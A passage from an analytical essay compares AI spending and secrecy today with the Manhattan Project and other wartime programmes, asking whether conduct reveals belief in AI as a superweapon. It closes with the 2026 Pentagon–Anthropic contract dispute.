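operations = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The sum in brackets adds three years of spending, with chips improving by 30% a year, and 2.2 × 10^10 is how many operations per second a dollar's worth of chips could perform at the start. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. The 0.4 accounts for chips doing useful work only part of the time, and the final 2 comes from using a less precise but faster number format. The result is almost 6,000 times the computing power that went into GPT-4. Spending the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP would give half as much.

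Berg and Ho then estimated how many chips American companies would own anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend. Using these chips to train one model would give about 3 × 10^29 operations. From this and their earlier estimate, they concluded that a training run could reach roughly 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They thought this feasible because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it give its own orders priority, much as Groves did with his AAA rating.

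Berg and Ho acknowledge two reasons to expect less. The government might start such a project only in a crisis over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips. Developers also have to run many smaller experiments before a very large one, and money does little to shorten that process.

The $244 billion a year for a government AI project was close to what the private sector was already going to spend on hardware, so the project would have added less money than a reader might expect from the name "Manhattan Project". Much of its advantage would have come from putting all the chips under one organisation, which would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five. In 1942, by contrast, no company was building uranium plants that the government could have combined.

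### Private capital expenditure in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have since spent far more than Berg and Ho's imagined project would have cost. In February, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reported that the four companies expected about $650 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier. Their plans had reached about $725 billion by spring. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put them at $720 to $740 billion at the end of October. Microsoft had lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

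Not all of this money is for AI, or stays in the United States. To estimate the American share, one can use the 70% that Epoch AI applied to data-centre networking equipment, which it considers consistent with where the largest data-centre companies invest. The AI share is less certain, because the companies also build warehouses and ordinary data centres. They spent roughly $150 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. If everything above that level were for AI, the AI share would now be about 80%. Other business has grown as well, so 75% is a reasonable assumption. For the middle of the October range, the estimate is therefore

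$730 billion × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ $383 billion

or about 1.2% of GDP, three times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. The comparison does not depend much on the 75%. American spending by the four companies comes to about $511 billion, so AI would have to account for only about a quarter of it to match the wartime 0.4%.

The estimate leaves out every other company. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. AI investment equal to 1.2% of GDP also does not necessarily add 1.2% to GDP. Many of the chips come from Taiwan, and Axios points out that statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Imported chips still count, however, when judging how much the companies are willing to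 spend.

The companies are now giving up other uses of their money to keep investing. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies invested $496.7 billion, almost all of the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had invested about 64% of what their operations brought in. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the same months of 2025. In the third quarter Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in. Finance.ua reports that investors responded to the results by cutting almost $900 billion from the market value of large technology companies.

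The companies also have customers, however. Third-quarter revenue from Google's cloud business, which rents computing power and AI to other firms, rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion and Amazon's grew 39% to $46 billion. Together, the three services' annualized revenue was about $157 billion higher than a year earlier. Some of the growth has nothing to do with AI, and revenue is not profit, so it's unclear whether the investments will pay off. But an executive could approve them because of these sales, without any thought of military power.

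### Federal spending on AI

The best available count of federal AI spending is in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which covers 1,743 contracts that mention AI in their description and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, over ten times the total for the previous batch of contracts. That is about $2.9 billion a year, or 0.009% of GDP and 0.04% of federal outlays. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP in its peak year was roughly 45 times as large.

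The contracts could grow much larger, to a potential value of $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it from the Defense Department. This is a ceiling, because in most of the largest contracts an agency sets the price with each order and may never order the full amount. If agencies spent it all over five years, the annual cost would be about $18 billion, or 0.06% of GDP. The spending would exceed the Manhattan Project's 1.0% of outlays only if it all came in a single year, and even then it would be less than 0.4% of GDP.

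A search for "artificial intelligence" misses the salaries of government researchers, computers that agencies buy under another name and, most importantly here, secret programmes. In 1944 a search of War Department contracts for "uranium" would have found very little, because Groves hid the project from nearly everyone. Public contracts therefore can't rule out a secret AI project, but combined with what is known about the industry, they make a very large one unlikely. $131 billion would buy so many chips that Nvidia's other customers would notice the shortage.

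The government's treatment of its suppliers is also evidence of whether it sees AI as a superweapon. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which according to Denford and colleagues effectively ended its federal work, including outside the Pentagon. Groves, by contrast, kept Oppenheimer against the advice of his own security officers because he thought nobody could replace him. If the Pentagon had seen Anthropic's models as a possible superweapon, it would have had a strong reason to seize them or come to terms with the company rather than give up using them. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so the episode is only moderate evidence that it didn't see the models that way.

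### Why the measures disagree

The figures side by side, with current shares calculated from a GDP of $32.8 trillion and outlays of $7 trillion unless the table gives another year:

| Programme or measure | Amount | Share of GDP | Share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $0.9 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo programme, 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4% | 2.2% |
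| Manhattan Project's GDP share today | $131 billion | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Manhattan Project's budget share today | $70 billion | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| National AI project in Berg and Ho, per year | $244 billion | 0.8% in 2025 | 3.5% |
| Capex of four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% | None |
| Estimated American part of that capex | $511 billion | 1.6% | None |
| Estimated American capex for AI | $383 billion | 1.2% | None |
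| Federal AI contracts, money committed per year | $2.9 billion | 0.009% | 0.04% |
| Federal AI contracts, full potential value over five years | $18 billion | 0.06% | 0.3% |

The 0.4% spent on the Manhattan Project was public money for a single weapon, so it is not a measure of effort in general. A reader who treated it as one would conclude from company spending alone that America is making an effort on AI three times as large as the Manhattan Project, or from federal contracts alone that it is barely trying.

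Stine wrote her comparison to help Congress decide whether energy research should copy the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and her reasons for doubt also apply to AI. The Manhattan Project had one clear goal and the government as its customer, whereas energy research had several goals and its inventions had to succeed in the market. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who add that neither historical project depended on many people and firms adopting a variety of technologies, as the companies' investment in AI does. If hospitals, banks and software firms don't find enough uses for AI, the companies will lose money however capable their models are, which is the kind of risk investors take when they finance a general-purpose technology.

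AI chips have many uses, and a company with too many chips can rent them out. K-25 could only enrich uranium, and the government was the only buyer, so most of the money spent on the bomb would have been lost if it had failed. A company with other uses for its chips risks less per dollar than the wartime government did, so it can justify spending with less confidence that its AI project will succeed.

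Executives who thought AI was a superweapon would probably invest heavily, but so would executives who merely expected high demand for computing or feared losing customers to a rival. High capital spending is therefore very weak evidence that executives see AI as a superweapon. Spending without hope of a sale would be stronger evidence. For example, a company might pursue several costly kinds of AI research in parallel in case one failed, or keep a large data centre for secret work while customers were waiting for capacity.

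### Whose beliefs the money reveals

Spending on the bomb in 1944 reflected the beliefs of a small group of people. Roosevelt, Stimson, Bush and Groves knew what the money was for, but most members of Congress did not. The budget also didn't reflect what the physicists believed. Szilard had taken the danger seriously since 1939, when he could raise only a $2,000 loan for his neutron experiment.

Capital spending by the four large companies mainly reflects what their executives expect customers to pay for. It is much weaker evidence about the people who build the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which only have to believe that the two companies will pay. The fall in share prices suggests that investors are less confident than the executives, but their doubts are about profits too.

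Federal spending is the relevant evidence of what the government believes about AI, though the gap of forty-five to one is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies are already building more data centres than a national project would have paid for, so a president who considers AI decisive can wait and use what they build. The government would still have to pay for things that companies have little commercial reason to buy, such as data centres that could withstand a foreign state's top-priority spying operations. Denford and colleagues could not tell from the public contracts how much of the federal money goes into building data centres of any kind. They interpret the fact that 87% of the firms have only one or two contracts as a sign that the government is still experimenting.

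## How well secrecy and spending tracked belief in other cases

If conduct is a good guide to belief, people who believe in a superweapon hide it and spend heavily on it, while others usually do neither. Letters, orders and interviews show what the people in charge of several other technologies believed about them, so one can check how often their conduct matched their beliefs. In the best-known success of this kind of reasoning, a Soviet physicist concluded from a gap in foreign journals that the West was building a bomb.

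### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union the next year, Flerov volunteered, and the air force trained him as a bomber engineer, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. In 1942 he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date the disappearance to the end of 1940. His own discovery had also drawn no comment, though it should have interested every nuclear laboratory. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books attributes the silence to authorities who did not want to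 reveal a bomb project, but in 1940 American physicists were still censoring themselves through Breit's committee.

Flerov concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. Journals were still publishing other kinds of physics, so the war alone did not explain the lack of fission papers. But he could not rule out every innocent explanation. Many American nuclear physicists, including Rabi and McMillan, had left their laboratories to work on radar, which would also have reduced the number of fission papers.

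Flerov was also lucky in his timing. American physicists had stopped publishing on fission in the summer of 1940, over a year before Roosevelt approved a larger effort. Kovalchuk and colleagues hide this delay by dating the Manhattan Project to the summer of 1940, when the United States had only a small research programme. If Flerov had read the journals early in 1941, he would have seen much the same gap and drawn the same conclusion, but the Americans had not yet decided to build a bomb. The gap was evidence that physicists were worried, and his conclusion about their government was right because by 1942 it shared that worry.

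Flerov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, and enclosed pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov did not answer. In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin, proposing a meeting on nuclear research and warning that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for the Soviet neglect of this research.

Nobody knows whether Stalin ever saw the letter that, in the popular version of the story, led him to start the Soviet bomb project. The New York Review of Books, in a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, finds it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence had better evidence in the British MAUD report, which had reached Moscow in October 1941. Holloway explained in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing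 with the report at first because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. On 28 September 1942, Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research, but only after news of German work on a bomb had come by another route.

In February 1941, before Flerov's appeal, Maslov urged the Soviet defence commissar to organise work on atomic energy for military purposes (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). He based his case on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. The papers that physicists published before secrecy began were therefore enough to convince a Soviet scientist, although they did not convince his government.

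### Stalin before and after Hiroshima

Stalin's order required only a report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Kurchatov, whom Stalin put in charge, doubted that the country could build one in time to use in the war. His laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff, and Holloway estimates that the whole project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. The Soviet government took the bomb seriously enough to pay for research, but it had more urgent uses for almost everyone who could have worked on it. An observer who judged by the project's size would have wrongly concluded that the government did not believe in the bomb.

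Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the Soviet atomic bomb project into a crash programme. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the western part of the country. By 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

In public, however, Stalin said that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Holloway thinks Stalin did not expect an American attack soon, but feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the terms of the peace. His conduct was a far better guide to his priorities than his words, but it does not prove that he considered the bomb decisive in war. He also wanted it to deprive the Americans of a diplomatic advantage, and a government may spend heavily on a weapon because it expects its rival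 to believe in the weapon's power.

### Radar, fuzes, codes and the B-29

During the war the Allies also funded and kept secret several technologies that no leader expected to give one country power over all the others. Both sides had radar from the start, but the British refused to fly the cavity magnetron, a small device that made radar much more precise, over enemy territory until early 1943. They feared the Germans would recover one from a wreck and copy it, and the Germans did recover one within days of the first flights.

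The Allies guarded the proximity fuze even more closely. It was a tiny radio set inside a shell that made it explode near its target. For most of the war, American commanders kept the fuze away from places where the enemy might recover an unexploded shell, because German gunners could have used a copy against Allied bombers. Until December 1944, ground troops therefore went without one of the best weapons available. The people who imposed this secrecy accepted that loss even though they thought they were protecting a much better shell, not a superweapon.

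Governments guarded codebreaking most strictly of all. About 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, near the end of the war, and the British government did not let them reveal until 1974 that they had broken the German Enigma cipher. By contrast, Americans could read an official account of the atomic bomb within a week of its first use. The bomb would still work if the enemy knew about it, but the Germans could have made the codebreakers' work useless by changing their ciphers. How strictly a government guards a secret therefore depends partly on how easily disclosure would destroy the secret's value, so a government may strictly guard even a modest advantage.

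Spending tracked belief no better than secrecy did. The bomb cost $1.9 billion. American radar is usually estimated to have cost around $3 billion and the proximity fuze around $1 billion, though both are round numbers rather than audited accounts. Codebreaking has no reliable total because its main cost was staff, who were spread across several services and two countries.

The B-29 bomber cost more than any of them. Nuclear Companion's *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?* gives an early estimate of $3.7 billion for 3,943 aircraft, nearly twice the cost of the bomb. At its unit price of $620,000, they would total only $2.4 billion, so the larger estimate probably includes factories or the high cost of the first aircraft. Even the smaller figure exceeds the bomb's cost. Some air force commanders hoped the B-29 could defeat Japan without an invasion, but they expected this to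 take hundreds of aircraft and many months, and they knew other countries could build heavy bombers too.

All these sums were small compared with the total cost of the war. Brookings estimates that the war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion in 1996 prices, and the bomb accounted for about 0.6% of that. A government spending that much can afford a $2 billion project even if it considers success quite uncertain.

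### The Smyth Report

The US government released Henry DeWolf Smyth's official history of the bomb project on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. The officials who approved it certainly believed in the bomb, yet they revealed how they had organised the project, which methods of enriching uranium they had tried, and that graphite reactors could make plutonium in quantity. According to the New York Review of Books, Soviet scientists used the report when they chose among the possible routes to a bomb.

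The officials had thought carefully about what to release. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves ordered the Smyth Report in anticipation of the bombings. In an account posted online by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, Smyth recalled that he first wrote a very complete draft. Officials then drew up criteria for what the report could contain, and Richard Tolman checked the text against them paragraph by paragraph. President Truman made the final decision, advised by Stimson, Bush, Groves and others. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) describes the result as a very delicate game between openness and secrecy.

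Smyth left out the implosion method and much of the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading" because it made the bomb look like the work of physicists, when the hardest problems lay in the other fields. The book did give that impression, but not necessarily on purpose. Much of the physics had been published before 1940, so cutting whatever would help a foreign bomb-maker would have left mostly physics anyway.

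Groves had tried to suppress harmless newspaper articles during the war, but he had a practical reason to approve the report, since publishing it would help him protect the remaining secrets. After Hiroshima, thousands of scientists and workers could at last say what they had been doing, and reporters were asking them. An official account set limits on what they could disclose. In his foreword, included in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report*, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Smyth gave a more democratic reason in a passage quoted by the University of Utah. He wrote that the people would have to decide what to do with atomic energy, and that they needed scientists who could explain it to them.

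The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb would work. After that, Groves lost little by admitting how big the project had been. Companies similarly lose little by announcing an AI model whose abilities rivals can already guess from earlier models. Such an announcement is weaker evidence that a company doesn't believe it is building a superweapon than the first public demonstration of an unexpected ability.

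### Germany in 1942

Germany began its uranium program before the United States did. In September 1939 the Army Ordnance Office took over uranium research and released physicists from military service, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. The physicists first met on 16 September, five weeks before the American Uranium Committee did. This looks like what a government would do if it believed in the bomb, and it frightened the refugees in America.

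In 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale programme. They and their physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war they were planning for, and the armaments industry needed the same workers and materials. Their estimate was reasonable, since the Americans took almost three years from Groves's appointment to the first test, even with far greater resources. British and American officials also expected a bomb to take years, but they thought the war would last long enough for them to use it.

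Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, also made it easy to refuse. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked him how much money he needed, he named a sum so small that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that historians still disagree about why. Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew how to make a bomb and concealed it. Others think he never worked out how much uranium a bomb would need. Holloway also describes an intermediate view, that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never made the effort to find out.

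Germany's uranium programme continued on a small scale, with perhaps 1,000 people. Germany could afford a large weapons programme, since it spent far more on the V-2 rocket, which it expected to fire before the war ended. An observer who knew only the uranium budget could not have told whether German leaders thought a bomb impossible, too slow or unnecessary. Similarly, a government that spends little on AI today may consider superintelligence decisive but expect it to arrive too late to matter to the people now in office.

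Rudolf Peierls, who had helped convince the British that a bomb was possible, tried something like Flerov's method on Germany. By his own account, he looked through the lists of university lectures in a German physics journal and found most of the physicists at their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. He correctly concluded that Germany had no crash programme. His method had an advantage over counting missing papers because it showed what the physicists were doing.

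### The review of cryptography papers

Forty years after Breit's review, a civilian field went through something very similar. In the 1970s American academics began publishing powerful new methods of cryptography, the science of secret codes. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had largely had the field to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that presenting such papers at a symposium might break arms export law. The NSA's director said the man had acted on his own, and the symposium went ahead.

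*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the dispute grew over the next three years. (Mitchel Wallerstein, a consultant to the National Academies, is not the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein.) The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret, then withdrew the order after protests. In 1980 the NSA objected to two grant proposals before the National Science Foundation, saying that publishing the results would seriously harm national security. It offered to discuss funding the work itself, but the foundation eventually funded both projects. One grant required the researcher to show officials any result that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for an answer.

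Landau writes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the NSA asked for prior review of papers on cryptography and got it. The review was voluntary. A study group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer, considered a compulsory system and rejected it. The members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They recommended a trial in which authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. If the author disagreed, a committee of five could review the case. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser would choose three. The author could still publish, whatever the committee decided.

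Davida, a member, opposed even this, partly because he thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It saw a danger in only two and settled both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would one day get past it, because submission was voluntary.

No official seems to have ended the arrangement. It mattered less as cryptography spread to companies and to other countries, where the NSA had less influence over authors. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. By 1996, when the National Academies published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, officials could also use export law against researchers, because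 explaining a controlled technology to foreigners at an open meeting in the United States could count as exporting it.

The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages and to protect American codes, some of which ran on equipment from just after the Second World War. It did not think that cryptography would give one country power over all others. So if AI companies jointly reviewed their papers, that alone would be weak evidence that they saw AI as a superweapon. The number of papers they withheld would be better evidence. The NSA raised concerns about roughly 4% of the cryptography papers it saw, whereas Breit's committee and the authors who cooperated with it removed fission from the journals so thoroughly that a Soviet lieutenant noticed its absence.

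### The cases side by side

The table sorts the cases by what the people in charge believed at the time.

| Case | Belief in a decisive weapon | Secrecy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb project, 1942–45 | Yes | Very strict | $1.9 billion |
| United States after Hiroshima, August 1945 | Yes | Published the outline, withheld the details | Kept the bomb plants running |
| Soviet project after Hiroshima | Partly, and feared the American monopoly | Very strict | Highest national priority |
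| Soviet project, 1942–45 | Thought it possible, but doubted it would be ready in time | Strict | About 1,000 people or fewer |
| German project from 1942 | Thought it possible, but too late for the war | Strict | About 1,000 people |
| Radar | No | Strict | About $3 billion |
| Proximity fuze | No | Very strict | About $1 billion |
| Codebreaking | No | Stricter than for the bomb | Unknown |
| B-29 | No, though some commanders thought it could defeat Japan | Ordinary wartime secrecy | $2.4–3.7 billion |
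| Cryptography review, around 1980 | No | Voluntary | Small research grants |

Every wartime project in the table was secret to some degree, so secrecy is weak evidence of what a project's leaders believed. Spending is a poor guide too, because the most expensive weapon was a bomber and two governments that thought an atomic bomb possible spent very little on it. Conduct that made sense only for one kind of weapon is better evidence. The best example is the absence of fission papers from journals that still published plenty of other physics.

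### A worked example with invented numbers

The odds formula shows how much weaker the inference from secrecy to belief is when secrecy is common. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a government believes a technology is a superweapon, and then learns that the government is keeping its work on the technology secret. The probabilities in the table are guesses, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

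| What the observer sees | Probability given belief | Probability given no belief | Ratio | Chance of belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy in peacetime | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% |
| Secrecy in wartime | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Silence on this subject alone in wartime | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

In wartime, for example,

odds afterwards = 1/9 × 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1/6

which is a probability of about 14%. The believers behave in the same way in all three rows. The evidence weakens in the second row because so many other people are also keeping secrets. Flerov was in the position of the third row, where the silence covered one subject and spared the rest.

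He also started from a probability higher than 10%, because he had worked on chain reactions and knew that a bomb might be possible. A reader without that knowledge could reasonably have drawn no conclusion from the same journals.

For AI the more important calculation starts from missing secrecy. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company's leaders believe in a superweapon, and then finds the company working quite openly in peacetime. If 90% of believers would have been secretive, and only 5% of others, the chance that the leaders believe falls to about 10%:

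odds afterwards = 1 × 0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.11

But the 90% comes from assuming that believers in peacetime would be as secretive as Groves was in wartime. If only half of them would be, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.95, and the chance of belief falls only to 34%. A company's openness could be strong or fairly weak evidence against belief, depending on what share of believers would be secretive in peacetime, which nobody has measured.

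### Few cases and one war

The cases above are too few to supply that number either. Suppose historians found four governments that had believed in a superweapon, and three of them had hidden it. Even if the four were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of believers who hide such a weapon would run from about 19% to 99%.

These cases are not a random sample. Historians know a lot about the bomb, radar and Enigma codebreaking because these projects succeeded and their records became public. Weapons that are still secret, or that their inventors believed in and then quietly abandoned, are much less likely to appear in a list like this. The cases are also not independent. Vannevar Bush's office oversaw American work on radar and the proximity fuze as well as the early work on the bomb, so some of their shared secrecy reflects the habits of one organisation.

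The war is the largest problem with using secrecy and spending to measure belief. Hahn discovered fission nine months before Germany invaded Poland, and every government that seriously considered a bomb before 1945 was at war or preparing for it, so nobody can say how much of their secrecy and spending was due to fission rather than the war. The nearest thing to a peacetime test is January to August 1939, when physicists published almost everything they found even though Szilard already feared a German bomb.

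## Competing explanations of the gap

AI companies sell nearly everything they build and guard it less well than the Army guarded the bomb, while the US government spends little on AI and lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. The simplest explanation is that the people in charge don't believe AI is a superweapon. Or they may believe it but be unable to act on it. They may also value AI mainly for its many uses, fear the AI itself more than a rival who owns it, or be at the stage governments had reached with fission in 1940. Several of these explanations can be true at once, since a president, a chief executive and a researcher may hold different views.

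### Disbelief

Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that there is about zero chance that a single system will exceed people in every kind of thinking by 2027, 2030 or even 2041. Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, takes his main reason from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote that computers "don't give a damn". War depends on goals, values and commitments. Armies have automated much of their sensing and shooting, and AI can fill in missing data, but people still have to judge what is worth fighting for. Lindsay therefore expects automation to make armies more dependent on human judgement.

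He also explains why people might talk as if they believed in a superweapon. AI firms want money for data centres, and they can gain from safety rules that burden smaller competitors. Defence contractors and procurement offices benefit when Congress fears that China will win the race to superintelligence. If these incentives fully explain the talk, the people making dramatic statements should sacrifice little. Some conduct fits this explanation. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

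But Anthropic and OpenAI also gave up sales in 2026 by restricting or shelving models, which a desire to impress investors doesn't explain well. An executive can also exaggerate for money and still privately believe much of the claim. Lindsay's near-zero estimate has become harder to defend since OpenAI's model produced hundreds of mathematical results in October, although he did expect machines to outperform people at many particular tasks. His doubts also aren't evidence of what Sam Altman or President Trump thinks.

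A person can also expect a lot from AI and still reject the superweapon claim. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, takes this position in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He doubts only the "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technology that would allow complete world domination. Wang writes that Chinese developers are behind, but not by years. They would probably build a superintelligence soon after the Americans did, much as the Soviet Union followed with the bomb, so the first country to have one would need to use its advantage almost at once. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, adds that being first with the bomb mattered greatly during the Second World War, but coming second mattered less in the Cold War. An official who agreed could believe that AI is as powerful as the bomb but that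 a lead of a few months isn't worth great sacrifices.

A little direct evidence suggests that officials' beliefs about AGI would affect what they do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants planned an American response to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. If real officials would respond the same way, Washington's caution suggests that few of them believe in such an advantage. But participants in an exercise can recommend drastic action without having to pay for it or defend it in court.

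### Belief without the power to act

Many people at AI companies would instead say that they take the danger seriously, but that a company that slowed down or locked up its work would fall behind others that didn't. RAND has modelled the race to AGI as one in which each side decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against risks such as an uncontrolled AGI or a war between great powers. The model suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

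A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen to people who sincerely fear a disaster. Each cell lists a company's chance of being first, then the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 50% first, 4% disaster | 30% first, 10% disaster |
| Company races | 70% first, 10% disaster | 50% first, 11% disaster |

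Let V be the value of being first and H the harm of the disaster. If the rival races, racing too adds 20 percentage points to the company's chance of being first and only one point to the risk. The company therefore races if

0.20 × V > 0.01 × H, or H < 20 × V

If the rival slows down, racing adds six points to the risk, so the company slows down as well if

0.06 × H > 0.20 × V, or H > 3.3 × V

A company that thinks the disaster would be ten times as bad as being first would be good will slow down if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race otherwise. A reliable agreement would therefore be enough to stop the race, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, a company races whatever the others do. An observer who sees a company racing can't tell whether its fears are sincere, because a company with sincere fears would also race if it didn't trust its rival.

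Free-speech and antitrust law add to the difficulty, as earlier sections explained, but neither requires a company to publish its methods or stops it from putting a camera in a conference room. No competitor or court forced the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The explanation therefore accounts for the companies' behavior better than the government's. Private ownership did hinder the government once, in 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic.

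### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion. Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this a simple request and said that no company would dictate how the military made operational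 decisions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anybody's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them, and said he had offered to help the Pentagon improve it.

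Trump and Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, telling every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these actions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the record the government submitted to justify them "slim". The Pentagon's formal letter was narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

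On the day Anthropic's deal with the Pentagon collapsed, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached one. Deseret News (2026) reported that OpenAI said it held the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against giving AI high-stakes decisions. OpenAI also claimed that its contract had better safeguards. If that is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits, and the dispute was partly about who would interpret them.

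The courts have disagreed about the case, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In August the California court struck down the designation under one, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority took to include a supplier with no hostile intent. The majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

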